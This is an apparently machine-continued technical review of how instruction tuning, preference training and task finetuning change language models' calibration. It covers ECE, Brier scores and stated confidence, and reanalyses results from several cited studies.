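Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 13.1 points and the Brier score by 0.065. They write these changes as percentages, but the table shows that they are absolute differences. In relative terms, ECE roughly tripled and the Brier score rose by 42%. The chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, ECE by 2.7 points and the Brier score by 0.015.

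ECE rose in all six pairs, but by anything from 2 to 32 points. In each family, the smaller model had the larger increase.

The test set was probably small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With 285 questions, a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence was spread evenly over the bins would have an expected ECE of about 5.7 points. The base models may therefore be close to calibrated, and the 2.2-point increase for Llama 3.1 70B could be chance. The increases for the Qwen3 4B and Gemma models are much too large to be chance. Chance adds less to a large ECE than to a small one, so if it accounts for most of the base models' ECE, the true average increase in calibration error is probably larger than 13.1 points.

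### Why the Brier score got worse

These Brier scores can't be sums over the four options, because such a sum would be at least half the error rate. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scores 0.123, and half its error rate is 0.130. The scores are consistent with the form of the Brier score that uses only the confidence in the top answer.

Higher accuracy improves this version of the Brier score very little. A calibrated model with accuracy a and the same confidence in every answer scores a(1 − a). Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 49.5% to 57.0%, which would lower this score only from 0.250 to 0.245.

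The calibration part rose far more. It is at least the square of ECE, because an average of squared gaps can't be smaller than the square of the average gap. For Gemma 3 4B, this lower bound rose from 0.004 before instruction tuning to 0.147 after it. If the base model's calibration part was close to its lower bound, worse calibration accounts for at least 0.143 of the 0.184 increase in the Brier score.

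The remaining 0.041 could also come from calibration, since 0.147 is only a minimum. Or the tuned model's confidence may distinguish right answers from wrong ones less well, which would make the refinement part worse despite the higher accuracy. If the model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence is 95%, which leaves little room for it to vary between answers. Fitting a temperature to both versions would help separate the two explanations.

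### What the pairs can't separate

The two models in a released pair differ in both training data and training objective, and in ordinary use they also differ in prompt format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues estimated the effect of prompt format by running the tuned models with and without the template. Of the 15.8-point rise in ECE, 13.1 points appeared with the plain prompt, so the template isn't the main cause. The template's smaller effect isn't completely isolated, because the wording of the instruction also changed slightly.

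The effects of the tuning data and the tuning objective are harder to separate. Accuracy might rise because the data contain exam-like questions, while calibration worsens because of the objective, and comparing the two released models would show only the combined result.

There is a good theoretical reason to suspect that the training objective explains the difference in calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that pretraining tends to remove simple calibration errors. If a base model were right on only 60% of the questions on which it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce its NLL, so pretraining should correct such a simple error.

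Training on preferences doesn't have this property. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, and a model earns 1 whenever it gives the preferred answer. If it gives A with probability p, its expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest at p = 1, whereas NLL is lowest at p = 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which limits the effect.

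*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also compares three related versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one finetuned on example answers, and one trained with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The preference-trained version was clearly miscalibrated, and the version finetuned on examples was less so. This supports the explanation, but preference training also uses different data. Confidence was also measured differently, as the share of a model's sampled answers that have the same meaning.

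Other comparisons of released models have found less consistent effects. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* tested 15 pairs with 1 to 13 billion weights and found that instruction tuning significantly worsened calibration overall, though the effect varied between models and between measures of uncertainty. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested models on sorting 500 voice assistant requests into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm, and found higher ECE after instruction tuning in five pairs and lower ECE in three.

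Instruction tuning raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 6.6 to 11.8 on MMLU but lowered it from 39.6 to 32.9 on the voice-assistant requests. The confidence measure may explain much of this difference. Ganesh and colleagues used the probability of the whole label as the model wrote it, without renormalising over the permitted labels. Confidence is therefore lower when the model spreads probability over several phrasings of an answer, or when the label is longer. Instruction tuning can change ECE on this task just by making the model more likely to keep to the listed labels.

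### A case where finetuning improved every metric

Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, finetuned two Ministral 3 models to predict whether a reader of a Luxembourgish news site would like or dislike a comment. The input for each prediction included between 3 and 72 of the reader's earlier reactions. The training set had 57,185 cases from 3,247 readers, and the test set had 13,759 cases from 783 other readers.

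The Brier score in the table uses the probability of only one of the two outcomes, so always predicting 0.5 scores 0.25. The simple baseline uses the share of likes among the reader's earlier reactions.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 59.0% | 6.4 | 0.248 | 65.8% | 63.5% |
| 3B, before finetuning | 49.1% | 16.5 | 0.281 | 66.3% | 64.8% |
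| 3B, after | 70.9% | 0.9 | 0.188 | 73.0% | 64.3% |
| 8B, before finetuning | 53.6% | 20.0 | 0.294 | 74.9% | 72.0% |
| 8B, after | 75.8% | 0.6 | 0.162 | 78.3% | 66.2% |

The larger model's final ECE of 0.56 points is about what a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance on this many cases. Finetuning lowered the ECE mostly by raising accuracy. Judging by the last two columns, the model's average confidence rose only from 73.6% to 75.3%, while its accuracy rose by 22 points to about the same level. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers also grew from 3 to 12 points, so confidence became a better indicator of which predictions were doubtful.

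The models were probably well calibrated partly because they went through this large training set only once. When a model hasn't trained on an example before, its training loss on that example also measures how well it predicts new cases, so unjustified confidence raises the loss. On WinoGrande-S, by contrast, the models trained on each question about 31 times.

The noisy labels probably helped too. Two readers with similar histories can react differently to the same comment, so no general rule predicts every label. If a model can predict only 76% of reactions, raising its confidence beyond about 0.76 increases the loss. Noise alone wouldn't prevent overconfidence, though, because a large model that saw the same noisy labels many times could memorise them.

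Schwager and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data or noise, so their experiment can't show how much each contributed. Finetuning on a few hundred of the same cases for 30 passes would be a useful test. They also started from models already instruction-tuned, so their result doesn't contradict the comparisons with base models. It shows that further finetuning on one task can produce good probabilities for that task.

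That result doesn't extend to all finetuning. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) examined 216 combinations of task, model and confidence score, covering translation, question answering and math with six models and 12 scores. Finetuning made the confidence scores worse in 112 combinations and better in 104, and the results before finetuning didn't predict which. The paper measured how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, which is closer to refinement than to ECE. Temperature scaling wouldn't change such a ranking in a two-option classifier, so it couldn't repair one that finetuning had made worse.

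### Confidence stated in words

Users of chat models often can't see token probabilities and have to ask the model how confident it is. The model generates this number as a separate output, and it can be much better or worse calibrated than the probabilities of the answer letters. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its probabilities, even after temperature scaling.

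When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, however, the tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models. Average ECE was 39 points for the base models, 55 for the tuned models with a plain prompt and 61 with the chat template. These values aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the models had to rate all four options separately and three of the four are always wrong. Although only one option could be right, the tuned models' confidence in the four options added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on which of three ways they were asked.

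They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own response than when it appeared in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered stated confidence by 18 percentage points on average and ECE from 61 to 43. For GPT-5.2, the difference in confidence was 11 points. This is an easy way to reduce overconfidence, but the drop in ECE doesn't show that the models got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because three-quarters of the options were wrong, lowering confidence in every option would also reduce ECE.

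Ordinary finetuning on a new task can make a model's stated confidence worse on other questions. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 4B facts about invented authors. Accuracy on those facts rose from 53.5% to 83.5%, but the Brier score of the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, worsened by 0.147.

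Accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points. If the model's stated confidence were always close to 100%, that loss alone would raise the Brier score by nearly 14 points. A training schedule that took smaller steps when the loss was high limited the drop in accuracy to 2.6 points, but the Brier score still worsened by 9.1 points, so the stated confidence had probably become less reliable.

Finetuning can also teach a model to state its confidence more accurately. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question and recorded how often the most common one appeared. They measured the accuracy of answers at each level of agreement and trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. On new questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, GPT-4.1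 mini's ECE fell from 61 points to 5, while its accuracy hardly changed. When they trained the model to state the agreement rate instead, ECE was still 31 points, because the model often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. Training on three datasets together lowered ECE from 33 to 20 on legal questions and from 23 to 18 on medical ones, but raised it from 10 to 18 on TruthfulQA. The model still became better at ranking its TruthfulQA answers, as the chance that a right answer received higher stated confidence than a wrong one rose from 67% to 73%.
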